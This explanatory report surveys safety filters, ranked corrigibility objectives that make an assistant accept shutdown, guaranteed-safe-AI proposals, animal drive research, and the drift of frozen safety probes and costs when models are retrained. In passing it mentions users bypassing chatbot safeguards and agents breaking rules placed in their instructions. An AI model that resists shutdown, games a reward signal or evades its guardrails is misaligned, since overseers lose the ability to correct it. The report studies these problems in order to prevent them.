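### Dangers the world model has never seen

A filter of this kind can fail badly if the robot enters a situation missing from its world model's training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car whose world model was trained without any examples of the car entering a certain danger zone. The model predicted that if the car drove in, it would jump to a safe place on the other side. A filter that relies on this prediction will let the car drive in.

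They modified the filter to treat the unfamiliar as dangerous. They trained a group of small networks, each starting from different random values, to predict the next latent state from the current one and an action. The networks agree about transitions like those in the training data and tend to disagree about unfamiliar ones. If u is the amount of disagreement and ε is the most that the engineers will accept, the new margin is

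$$\tilde{\ell} = \min\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\varepsilon - u)\}$$

where z is the latent state and κ is a positive constant. The margin becomes negative if the classifier recognises a failure or if the networks disagree too much. The filter has to check the transition as well as the resulting state, because the place to which the imagined car jumps looks perfectly familiar.

Seo and colleagues tested both filters on a simulated robot that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. They used one controller trained by reward and another trained to imitate safe demonstrations, and repeated the test with blocks of varying size, weight and friction. The table gives the share of runs that failed.

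| Controller and blocks | No filter | Earlier filter | Uncertainty-aware filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-trained, standard | 41% | 30% | 20% |
| Imitation-trained, standard | 44% | 51% | 15% |
| Reward-trained, varied | 52% | 49% | 22% |
| Imitation-trained, varied | 58% | 62% | 31% |

The earlier filter made the imitation-trained controller slightly worse than no filter. When such a filter wrongly rates an action as safe, its fallback policy can replace a harmless movement with a harmful one. The new filter reduced failures in every case, but the robot ran out of time more often. With the imitation-trained controller and standard blocks, unfinished runs rose from 4% to 28%.

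On a real robot arm playing Jenga, the researchers replayed 50 recorded movement sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 82% of replays with the earlier filter and 8% with the new one.

The researchers also tried making uncertainty a cost instead of a limit. A controller that was penalized in proportion to the networks' disagreement failed in 63% of runs with standard blocks and 95% with varied ones. Adding the filter to that controller lowered the failure rates to 26% and 36%. This supports the case for limits, although they report only one penalty weight, and a heavier one might have done better.

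Seo and colleagues prove a limit on how often their filter raises false alarms in familiar situations, but this doesn't prove that the filter is safe. They chose the threshold, ε, with a statistical method called conformal prediction, which uses recordings held back from training. For the block task, the method guarantees that a new recording of the same kind will, with at least 95% probability, have at least 95% of its transitions below ε. The guarantee doesn't limit how often the filter misses an unfamiliar danger, and a prediction can be wrong in familiar situations too.

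If even the fallback policy would lead somewhere unfamiliar, the modified robot can stop and wait for a person. That is sensible for an arm holding a wooden block, but Pandya and colleagues point out that doing nothing can be dangerous, as when an AI system refuses to steer a car that is speeding towards an obstacle.

### Ranked objectives

Engineers can also protect a safety term by ranking it above the task, so that the agent considers the task only when choosing between plans that are equally safe. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses such a ranking to make an assistant corrigible, meaning it accepts correction and shutdown.

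The assistant has five separate scores, ranked in order. The first, for deference, is +1 if the assistant waits for a person's approval and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off. The second penalizes changing the chance that the off switch works. The third is +1 if everything the assistant says is true and −1 if not. The fourth penalizes actions that change how well other goals could be achieved. The fifth is the ordinary task score.

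Nayebi still adds the five scores with weights, as LeCun does. A weighted sum can behave like a ranking if the task score has a maximum and every violation carries at least some minimum penalty. In the earlier example, suppose no task cost could exceed 1 and any harmful plan had a harm score of at least 0.1. Any weight on harm above 10 would then make a harmful plan lose to a harmless one, whatever the task.

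The same reasoning works for all five scores. Let B be the largest possible size of the task score, and c the smallest penalty for an action that damages other goals. If B is 1 and c is 0.1, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. The assistant then loses 68 points if it acts without approval, because its deference score falls from +1 to −1. It could gain at most 67 from the truthfulness, impact and task scores.

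Nayebi proves that these weights work in a one-round game where the assistant and the person may each see only part of the situation. The assistant can act, switch itself off or wait. If it waits, the person either approves the action or switches the assistant off. In every optimal strategy, the assistant waits, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth, avoids side effects and then does the task as well as it can. This holds even if the person makes poor decisions. The proof assumes that the five scores measure exactly what they should and that the assistant finds an optimal strategy.

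Nayebi also proves that an assistant can obey perfectly and still do harm. To show that the assistant benefits people on balance, he has to assume that the person switches it off whenever its action is expected to be worse than shutdown.

He then allows for errors in the scores and in the assistant's planning. The probability of a violation in one round is at most the total error times a constant, which depends on how far the weights exceed the required minimum. For the weights given above, the constant is about 11, so a total error of 0.01 allows a violation probability of up to 11%. Multiplying every weight by ten would not help, because it would also multiply the effect of any error in the scores.

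The result for longer tasks is much weaker than it looks. Nayebi's theorem covers agents that act over many rounds and can create copies of themselves, but it requires every safety margin to be larger than anything the agent could gain in later rounds. If γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each further round, the condition is

$$\Delta_j > \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,B_{\max}$$

where Δ_j is a safety margin and B_max is the sum of the four safety weights and the largest weighted task score. The margin for side effects cannot exceed the fourth weight. Since the first three weights are all larger than the fourth, B_max is more than four times that margin. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9.

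An agent with such a discount factor gives an event two rounds away less than 1/81 of the weight of a present one, so it would have little reason even to walk across a kitchen. Larger gaps between the weights cannot solve this, because they also increase B_max. The ranking may still work for agents that plan further ahead, but the theorem does not cover them.

Ranking the costs would fit easily into LeCun's equations. Engineers would have to cap the task cost and the critic, fix the weights so that the configurator could not reverse the order, and ensure that every harmful plan had a clearly higher harm score than any harmless one. The cap on the critic is the hardest to accept, because LeCun relies on the critic to represent everything beyond the planner's horizon.

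### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should show that an AI system is safe before they use it, much as engineers do for aircraft and nuclear power plants. Its co-authors include Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio.

Their scheme has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the kitchen robot, the specification might be that the chance of cutting anyone stays below one in a million per hour. The verifier would have to prove this for every situation the world model allows, not just those that testers tried.

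Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone is too weak for powerful systems. They note that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users bypassed its safety measures within a day of its release. A million safe miles are weak evidence that a self-driving car will stay safe if human drivers later begin to drive more aggressively around it. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory.

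The guarantee can be an absolute proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a limit that becomes more accurate with more computation. Each holds only relative to the world model, so Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover all future effects relevant to safety and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. The world model in LeCun's design learns to drop details it cannot predict, which makes it a poor fit for this role unless someone can show that none of those details matter for safety.

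Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever break his safety conditions. Such a program could also decide whether any given computer program ever finishes, which is known to be impossible (the halting problem). Checking a fixed number of steps is feasible, so developers can ask for a guarantee that covers a limited period, such as the next hour. They can also build agents simple enough to verify.

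*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is a position paper, and the largest attempt to carry out its programme has since changed direction. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded that attempt, Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple launched. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the part meant to develop a general-purpose method for using powerful AI under such guarantees "has been cancelled as part of a strategic pivot". In an interview, ARIA (2025) said another part would no longer focus narrowly on systems that control physical machinery and would develop tools for mathematical assurance more widely, including for software and computer hardware.

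ARIA attributes the change to the rapid advance of AI. Its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* proposes using fleets of AI agents to produce formally verified work faster and at a larger scale than people could. The verifier therefore looks like the easiest of the three components to obtain. Software also suits the scheme better than a kitchen does, because a program's behaviour follows exact rules, while any model of a busy cook is an approximation.

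### A limit is only as good as its model and its labels

Hard limits close the four gaps in LeCun's proposal, but engineers then have to get the world model and the definition of failure right. A sceptic could argue that this gains nothing, because engineers who can't write a good cost for harm can't write a good limit on it either, and a robot that misjudges a situation can still hurt someone while obeying its limit.

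The candy experiment supports this. Nakamura and colleagues trained their filter only on red Skittles bags, but it also prevented spills with green and purple bags and on a table with a black cloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. With one of them, the filter began to intervene before the spill but could not prevent it. The researchers suspect that their system recognised the new bags as similar objects but could not predict how they would move.

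Failure labels are just as important. Seo and colleagues trained filters for the simulated car on 1,000 recordings of expert driving in which the car never reached a point where a crash was unavoidable. The earlier filter then scored 0.50 at telling safe states from unsafe ones, no better than guessing, and the uncertainty-aware filter scored 0.84. When they added 1,000 recordings of random driving, which included many crashes, both scored 0.97. Treating the unfamiliar as dangerous can therefore make up for much, but not all, of the missing data.

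Nakamura and colleagues could easily spill sweets 150 times for a training set, but engineers cannot injure cooks to collect examples. They could stage accidents with dummies and blunt knives, though the filter would then have to recognise real danger by its resemblance to the staged accidents.

Learned limits for language-model agents have the same weakness, because a block is absolute only once the classifier has recognised the danger. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small world model on labelled examples to predict the risk of an agent's next action, and blocks the action if the risk is too high. In a live test, it achieved the best balance of safety and usefulness among the guardrails compared, with a safety rate of about 73% and 90% of task performance preserved.

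The sceptic's argument is weaker where the forbidden action is easy to check. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) studied rules for language-model agents that use software tools in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. In one benchmark, an airline's agent may not cancel a flight the passenger has already taken. The agent sometimes broke this rule even though it was in its instructions. An ordinary program can look up whether the flight has departed and, if so, refuse the cancellation, without a world model or a learned classifier.

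Hong and colleagues found that such programs could enforce 74% of the requirements they analysed in three benchmarks, and that 95% of those needed only simple checks. When the requirements were only in the agents' instructions, the agents broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. The checks eliminated a large class of these violations, and the agents completed as many tasks as before or more, perhaps because they looked for a permitted action when one was refused.

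These results come from agents with narrow jobs and a fixed set of tools. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks and found that 85% had no requirement precise enough to verify. The rest were all for narrow agents like these. For a general-purpose agent, people often haven't decided what the limit should be.

Enforced limits could prevent some of the harm a kitchen robot might do, but not all of it. Engineers could cap the speed of its arm whenever the gripper holds a knife, using sensors in the joints and gripper instead of the learned latent state. That limit would hold even if the world model badly misjudged the cooks, but it would not stop the robot from slowly putting the knife down within a child's reach.

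## Do inborn drives keep governing animals that learn?

LeCun, Hinton and their critics disagree about whether inborn drives are good evidence for hardwired costs, whether a fixed cost keeps working when the agent relearns its world model or gets better at searching for plans, and whether the agent would tamper with it. LeCun and Hinton both cite instincts as evidence, so this report considers the evidence from animals first.

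If the comparison holds, an animal's drives should keep steering it towards what its body needs, however much it learns. Researchers have tested this mainly with hunger, thirst and salt appetite, mostly in rats and mice. These drives are much simpler than the parental care and empathy that LeCun and Hinton hope to copy, but experimenters can measure both the drive and the need behind it.

### Reward as relief

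The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word "homeostasis" in the 1920s. Some of the corrections that keep a body near its set points are automatic, such as shivering. Others require the animal to act, and it has to learn what to do, as when a thirsty rat must find out where the water is.

Clark Hull's drive theory, published in 1943, was meant to explain how animals learn. A need creates a drive, an unpleasant state that makes the animal restless. If the drive falls just after some action, the animal becomes more likely to repeat that action in the same situation. Olds (1958) described this theory in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* in order to attack it. He explained that, in Hull's view, a drive and a punishment are the same thing, and a reward is only the reduction of a drive. He later summarized the theory as a law in *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*: "Learning occurs only when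 discomfort is relieved."

Hull's theory that animals learn only from the relief of a need would strongly support LeCun's proposal. If it were true, everything an animal learned would serve its needs, and a cleverer animal would simply be better at meeting them.

### Sweetness without food

Saccharin tastes sweet but passes through the body chemically unchanged, so it meets no nutritional need. In 1950 the psychologists Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby reported that it still works as a reward for rats, which prefer it to water and will learn a task to get it.

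Hull's defenders answered that a rat might have learned to like sweetness because sweetness had so often come with calories. In that case, the liking should fade once the rat has tasted enough sweetness without calories. Sheffield and Roby argued that it does not fade in hungry rats, and that the taste is therefore a reward in its own right.

Later work suggests that saccharin is a poorer reward than sugar. Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues (2012), in *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food*, found that taste without nutrition makes animals prefer something and consume more of it, but reinforces behaviour much less than taste with nutrition. The animals worked harder for sugar over time, but not for saccharin. Their bodies evidently register whether they have received nutrition, and this affects what they will work for.

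That check does not always protect the animal. The psychologist Elliot Valenstein found in 1967 that well-fed rats preferred a 3% glucose solution to saccharin, which has no calories. During 30 days of restricted food, they switched to the saccharin even though they were short of calories. Other experimenters have not always obtained this result, and having some glucose available may have made the saccharin more attractive.

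### Rats that worked for an electric current

A chance observation did more damage to Hull's theory. Olds had put an electrode into a rat's brain, in or near the hypothalamus, a small region that helps regulate hunger, thirst and body temperature. He gave the rat a half-second pulse of current each time it entered one corner of a large open box. The rat left the corner and came back, then left more briefly and came back again. Olds and his instructor, Peter Milner, then mapped where in the brain stimulation had this effect, and published the result as *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954).

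Each rat could deliver the current to itself by stepping on a pedal. When the pedal did nothing, a rat stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, mostly by accident, and then five times an hour or less. When the pedal delivered a rewarding current, the rate rose to at least 200 an hour. It was often about 5,000 when the electrode was towards the back of the hypothalamus, and the highest rates reached 7,000. In an early sample of 76 electrodes, rats sought the current at 36 and avoided it at 11.

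Under Hull's theory, a drive is a strong input to the nervous system that animals act to reduce, so the rats should have tried to turn off the electric current to their brains. Some of Olds's colleagues suggested that each pulse left a kind of itch, which the next pulse relieved. But rats still ran straight through a maze to get the current after 24 hours without it, and no itch could have lasted that long.

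Rats' drive for electrical brain stimulation was also often stronger than their hunger. To get the stimulation, they crossed a grid that gave their feet painful shocks, and some tolerated at least twice as much shock as rats that hadn't eaten for a day would tolerate to reach food. One rat pressed a lever for stimulation more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again. Rats with electrodes in the forebrain slowed down considerably when they could press all day, while those with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed until they were exhausted.

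Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, examined how rewarding brain stimulation affects a hungry animal's efforts to get food. Olds describes a similar experiment in *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*. The rats could feed for 45 minutes a day, just long enough to stay healthy. When brain stimulation was also available, they almost stopped eating and would have starved if the experimenter had not stepped in. Pressing the stimulation pedal used up time they needed at the food pedal, so the experiment does not show what rats would do with food available all day. It does show that an animal can have normal hunger and know where the food is, yet still fail to eat.

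A person wired the shortcut into the rat's brain, which no rat could have done for itself, and the rat only had to discover it. Whether an artificial agent would build such a shortcut for itself is a question for the theory of tampering.

### Hunger cells that fall quiet before the meal

Even without electrodes, the signals behind hunger and thirst do not always match the needs they serve. AgRP neurons, a group of cells in the hypothalamus, become active when the body runs short of energy. If researchers activate them artificially, a well-fed mouse eats voraciously. Biologists long assumed that these cells only monitored hormones and nutrients in the blood, and would fall quiet gradually as a meal was digested.

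Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, recorded the activity of hunger cells in awake mice. They gave the cells a protein that glows more brightly when the cells are active, and measured the light through an optical fibre. After a night without food, each mouse got a pellet of ordinary chow. The signal from the hunger cells dropped by 37% within five minutes, and about 96% of that drop came before the first bite.

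The cells responded specifically to food, since a rubber stopper of similar size had almost no effect. Peanut butter lowered the signal by 54%, and by 39% when the mouse could see and smell it but not reach it. In mice that had eaten their fill, chow had no effect, but peanut butter still lowered the signal by 24%. When the researchers took the food away, the activity rose again, about ten times more slowly than it had fallen.

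Chen and colleagues interpret the drop as a forecast. The cells' activity falls in advance by roughly as much as the coming meal would lower it, and returns to its earlier level if no meal follows. A mouse may still eat after its hunger cells have quietened because it has learned that hunger comes back unless it eats. Another possible reason is that the cells' influence outlasts their activity, as *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* found. The cells that drive thirst had no such after-effect. Mice did not drink more when those cells had been stimulated for an hour before water arrived.

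*Nutritive, post-ingestive signals are the primary regulators of AgRP neuron activity* (2017) found that the sight and smell of food, which let a mouse forecast a meal, quickly reduce the activity of these hunger-driving neurons, but only briefly. A lasting reduction takes longer and depends on calories. A mouse that smells a meal but does not eat it will therefore soon be hungry again.

Thirst works in a similar way, but seeing water is not enough to quieten the neurons that promote it. Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*, recorded these neurons in mice deprived of water overnight. The neurons' activity began to fall at the first lick and was much lower within a minute, though after five minutes the blood was still as concentrated as it had been. The mice stopped drinking just as the activity returned to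 normal, long before the water could have reached their tissues. Neither looking at water nor licking an empty bottle affected the neurons.

Two tests by Zimmerman and colleagues show that the cells can quieten without any improvement in hydration. Strongly salty water, which worsens dehydration, quietened them as fast as fresh water did, and their activity rose again only after about a minute. A piece of cold, dry metal in the mouth also quietened them. When the researchers then used light to silence the same cells in dehydrated mice, the mice stopped drinking even though they still needed water.

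It makes sense for a mouse to stop drinking based on a forecast, because swallowed water takes tens of minutes to reach its blood. If it drank until its blood had recovered, it would drink far too much. An engineer building a robot with slow sensors would want a forecast for the same reason. But the animal then acts on an estimate of its condition, so anything that produces the same estimate will produce the same behaviour.

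### What an estimate does to the reward

Keramati and Gutkin build this estimate into their model. In the basic version, an animal's reward for food is the amount by which the food lowers its drive. But an animal has to judge food by taste and smell, long before digesting it. They therefore replace the true effect of the food, K_t, with a sensory estimate, K̂_t:

$$r(H_t, \hat{K}_t) = D(H_t) - D(H_t + \hat{K}_t)$$

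The body still changes by the true amount, so H_{t+1} = H_t + K_t. On this account, saccharin is rewarding because its taste makes the animal overestimate its nutritional content.

An animal misled by taste can repeat the mistake indefinitely. Take the earlier example of an animal 10 units short of energy. The first unit of real food earns a reward of 19, and the ten units that bring the animal to its set point earn 100 in total. Now suppose a sip of saccharin tastes like one unit of food but provides no energy. The first sip also earns 19, but it leaves the animal 10 units short, so every later sip earns 19 too. After ten sips, the animal has earned 190 and is as hungry as when it began. Keramati and Gutkin's theorem does not cover this case because it assumes an unbiased estimate.

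The model also fits an older experiment in which thirsty animals learned to press a green key for water. The experimenters then disconnected that key and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth for some animals and the same amount directly into the stomach through a tube for others. The animals that tasted the water soon switched to the yellow key and pressed it until they had had enough. The others showed no interest in it, though it would have relieved their thirst just as well. Taste therefore drove the learning, but when animals received part of their water each way, only the total amount determined when they stopped.

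The evidence on food is less clear-cut. SSIB's *Ingestive Classics* describes a 1988 study in which rats drank a flavoured solution while a pump put carbohydrate into their stomachs. They came to choose that flavour 96% of the time, and still preferred it long after the infusions stopped. An animal can therefore learn what to eat from the effects of nutrients it never tasted. The result also counts against Hull, because the rats had unlimited chow and so had no shortage to relieve.

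An engineer could copy the better half of this design, which corrects forecasts with measurements. A robot might use its world model to forecast how much charge a socket will supply, then measure the battery a few minutes later and correct the forecast. If the socket is dead, the robot soon stops valuing it. This works because a simple sensor can read the battery's voltage, but nobody has a comparable sensor for whether the cook is happy.

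### A drive that redirects behaviour at once

The strongest evidence for LeCun comes from an experiment with rats and very salty water. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested whether an animal must learn afresh when its needs change. Whenever one lever came out of the wall, a tube squirted a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth, which rats find disgusting. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

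One night the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of a severe salt shortage, which these rats had never experienced. The next day, they presented the levers again, at first without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it, sniffed it and nibbled it, even though the salt solution had always tasted disgusting to them. They pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day, treated the sugar lever as before and ignored the third. After several days with free access to salt, the rats had partly gone back to avoiding the salt lever.

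An animal that had stored only how good or bad each lever had been would have stayed away until it tasted the salt again. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain recalculates a cue's value by combining what the animal has learned about the cue with its current bodily state. Keramati and Gutkin's formula produces the same reversal, because extra salt raises the drive of an animal at its set point and lowers the drive of one that is short of salt. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* extends their theory to the brain's reward signals for salt.

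But other rats have failed a very similar test. Byrnes compares the two results in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*. In experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers later tested the rats when they were thirsty, with both devices disconnected so that neither gave a reward. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty favoured the lever.

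Byrnes thinks distance from the reward explains much of the difference. In his account, the brain's hardwired steering subsystem gets information about the future only through a few learned predictions, such as that salt is about to arrive, and these fade within seconds. The salt came eight seconds after the lever appeared, while the thirsty rats had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. Even within one experiment, rats that had learned to get food while hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full, but did not open the flap.

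Dickinson noticed the same thing in himself on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. This gave him an aversion to watermelon, but the aversion did not affect his plans. The next morning he set off to buy more, and he began to feel nauseous only when he could see the stalls.

Byrnes admits that other explanations are possible. The drives for salt and for sugar water may work differently, or the rats may have been slightly short of salt earlier in their lives and generalised from that. The difference between the two results still matters for LeCun's design. His planner applies the intrinsic cost to each state it predicts, so a robot whose battery suddenly ran low could, like the salt-deprived rats, immediately give a higher value to a charger it had always avoided. It could do this over more than eight seconds if its world model was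 accurate. Beyond the planner's horizon, the robot would have to rely on the critic, which learned from costs incurred in other conditions. There it might behave like the thirsty rats that had never tried sugar water when they needed it.

### How people get around their drives

People have inborn drives too, and have found more ways around them than any other animal. Artificial sweeteners, the most familiar example, supply the taste that once indicated calories, and people buy them because they lack those calories. Swithers and Davidson tested in rats whether such sweeteners also weaken the link between sweetness and calories, so that a sweet taste triggers less of the body's usual preparation for food.

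Contraception lets people act on sexual desire without having children. Desire spread through our ancestors because those who had it left more offspring, but what people want is sex, intimacy or a partner, and most of them can distinguish these from having a baby. The desire is as strong as ever and still strongly affects what people do, but when they use contraception, it no longer produces the offspring that explain why it exists.

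Appetite drugs act on the signal itself. *Neuropeptides at the crossroad of fear and hunger* lists GLP-1, a gut hormone, among those that suppress eating. Drugs such as semaglutide imitate it, so people feel full after eating less, which helps many of them greatly. Zachary Knight, whose laboratory made the recordings of hunger cells, told UCSF (2015) that wanting dessert after dinner "doesn't require hunger at all", and that food's rewarding side is probably what drives obesity. Someone who takes the drug may serve the body's needs better than someone who obeys every craving.

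Hunger strikers feel hunger but refuse to act on it. In 1981, ten republican prisoners in Northern Ireland starved themselves to death for a political cause. They had a working hunger drive, knew what would happen, and had food within reach. LeCun could reply that loyalty, pride and anger at injustice also grow out of inborn drives, and that one set of instincts simply outweighed another. He may well be right, but an engineer still couldn't rely on a drive that other drives can outweigh.

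A fixed cost can fail in three ways. It can misrepresent the situation, as the taste of a sweetener does. It can be accurate but overridden, as the hunger strikers' drive to eat was. Or it can determine behavior but reward the wrong thing, as sexual desire often does by rewarding something other than reproduction.

### How far the analogy goes

The biology supports part of LeCun's argument. Hunger and thirst persist through years of learning, and the salt experiment shows that a fixed drive can reverse a rat's learned habit at once, in a state the rat has never been in. These findings count against the view that a flexible learner must outgrow its built-in costs. The experiments give much less support to the claim that a lasting drive leads to a good result, because the animals kept acting on taste, smell and nerve signals even when these no longer matched their needs.

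Evolution is also a flawed model for both sides of this debate because natural selection had no intentions. Nobody designed sexual desire to produce children, so critics of LeCun go too far if they present contraception as a creature betraying its maker. Nor can LeCun and Hinton treat parental love as a design that worked. It exists because animals that cared for their young left more descendants, and no one had specified beforehand what it should achieve. An engineer, by contrast, hardwires a cost to achieve a particular result, which the robot can fail to produce.

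Engineers also have advantages that evolution lacked. They can test a cost before using it, measure some things directly instead of relying on proxies such as taste, and correct the next version on purpose. But the costs they build must be more reliable than inborn drives, because a kitchen robot that was gentle with only most cooks would not be safe to work beside. A drive can spread through a species if it works a little better on average than the alternatives. Human parental care, for example, has lasted although some parents neglect or even kill their children.

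## Does a fixed cost keep its meaning when the world model is retrained?

A rat's thirst depends largely on inborn signals, such as water on its tongue and the concentration of its blood. LeCun's intrinsic cost, by contrast, takes only the latent state as input, and the network that produces that state keeps learning after engineers freeze the cost.

Suppose the kitchen robot's latent state consists of two numbers. One is high when a blade is near a person, and the other is high when the room is bright. With the knife beside a cook's arm in a dim kitchen, the latent state is (0.9, 0.2). The blade term returns the first number, so the cost is 0.9. The engineers then retrain the world model on new video, and the two numbers swap places. The same scene now has the latent state (0.2, 0.9), and the frozen term returns 0.2. The latent state still shows that the knife is near the cook, but the robot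 now plans to avoid bright rooms instead of keeping blades away from people.

Byrnes's post on LeCun's design collects everything specific that LeCun wrote about the intrinsic cost, and none of it deals with this problem.

### What training leaves free

LeCun's JEPAs learn by predicting one latent state from another. If a programmer swapped the same two numbers in every latent state and adjusted the predictor to match, the predictions would be just as accurate. Training could therefore produce the numbers in any order.

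Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Social-JEPA*, state this more generally. Let f be the encoder, which turns an observation x into a latent state, and let p be the predictor. If f and p predict perfectly, then so do

$$f_A(x) = A f(x), \qquad p_A(z) = A\,p(A^{-1}z)$$

for any invertible matrix A. Such a matrix can swap the latent numbers, mix them, or stretch some and shrink others.

*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) adds a second requirement, that the latent states over many observations form an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud with the same spread in every direction. This rules out stretching the latent states, which would make the cloud oval. But rotation doesn't change a round cloud, so the encoder can still rotate the latent states freely.

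A rotation can do more harm than a swap. Suppose retraining turns the axes by 45 degrees, so that the first latent number becomes (blade + brightness)/√2. The frozen term now assigns a cost of 0.64 both to a blade beside an arm in a dark room, originally encoded as (0.9, 0), and to a bright room with no blade near anyone, originally (0, 0.9), so it can no longer distinguish them.

### What the proofs cover

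Under certain conditions, rotation and reflection are the only freedom left, as Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove. They assume that the true state of the world, z, consists of independent quantities with Gaussian distributions, and that it changes from one moment to the next by

$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$$

where η is fresh random noise and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. If the encoder meets both of LeJEPA's requirements as well as possible, its latent state is Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection. The encoder has then lost nothing and distorted nothing, so a single matrix could undo the change.

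They also prove that a planner using these latent states finds the same plan, at the same cost, as one that uses the true state. The theorem applies only to costs that no rotation changes, so it doesn't give LeCun the assurance he needs for a blade term, which depends on one particular direction in the latent space. The researchers tested the result on reaching a goal, a task that survives retraining well because the new encoder also encodes the goal. A guardrail frozen in the old coordinates is not updated when the encoder changes.

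Real data may not meet the conditions. Klindt and colleagues trained encoders on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian distribution, a linear function of the true angles explained up to 95% of the variation in the latent state. A linear function never explained more than half of the variation when the images came from an agent performing a task with the arm.

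Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, report that LeJEPA does not produce a round cloud. This weakens the assurance that retraining will only rotate the latent state. Retraining can still rotate it, because rotating an encoder doesn't change its score on the training objective, whatever the shape of its cloud. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) adds that directions and joint angles don't fit a Gaussian target because they wrap around, and that forcing them to fit one can distort the latent space.

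Some newer methods remove the mixing. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If one latent number mixes the two positions, a correction meant for the cup can also shift the knife. The method looks for the rotation in which each latent number affects as few parts of the observation as possible. *DSReg* proves that this recovers the separate quantities, provided that no two of them affect exactly the same parts and that certain effects don't cancel out.

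Even then, retraining can change the order and the signs of the numbers. The swap in the kitchen example could still happen, and a change of sign would be worse, because a blade beside an arm would then score −0.9 and the planner would favour actions that put it there. An engineer could easily fix both problems by using a few labelled scenes to find the blade number and its sign, but those scenes would not be enough to undo an unknown rotation of a thousand numbers. Zheng and colleagues have tested the method only on simulated and rendered scenes. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) reaches a similar result by using the agent's actions, but the scale of each recovered number may also change.

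### How frozen readers fare in practice

These proofs only cover what training permits. A network that continues training from its current weights may stay close to its old encoding, so experiments are needed to measure how far it drifts.

The most closely related experiments use probes, small classifiers that detect some property from a network's internal numbers. Engineers would probably build the blade term similarly, training a small function on labelled scenes and then freezing it. Most of the studies below use language models and measure a probe by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

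Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that small language models drifted so much that frozen probes did little better than guessing within 1,500 further training steps. A linear map plus a constant shift, fitted without labels, restored the probes in all nine cases, so the information was still there. Rotation alone accounted for only about half of the drift.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, with almost no loss in performance. The direction separating unsafe from safe requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC on a separate set of test prompts changed by only −0.015 to +0.053. A 35-degree turn on its own would still leave an unchanged probe with 82% of the original signal, since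 cos 35° is about 0.82. The successors were also fine-tuned versions of finished models, and their representations may change less than those of small models still in training.

In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 while a model underwent reinforcement learning on coding tasks. When the probe was refitted at each stage, its score still fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered only about half of the loss. The rest of the loss may have occurred because the model no longer kept some information in a form the probe could use.

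A good AUC would not be enough for a planner, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while a weighted cost depends on their size. In the earlier example of two routes to the chopping board, the direct route scored 2 on the blade term, which had a weight of 5. Its total cost was 14, so the planner chose the route round the table, which cost 8. Suppose retraining shrinks every blade score to a third. The order and the AUC stay the same, but the direct route now costs about 7.3, so the planner chooses it. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found a similar problem with thresholds. Refitting a probe after an update changed its AUC by a median of no more than 0.01, but the old threshold no longer gave the intended rate of false alarms. A hard limit on a learned danger score could fail in the same way.

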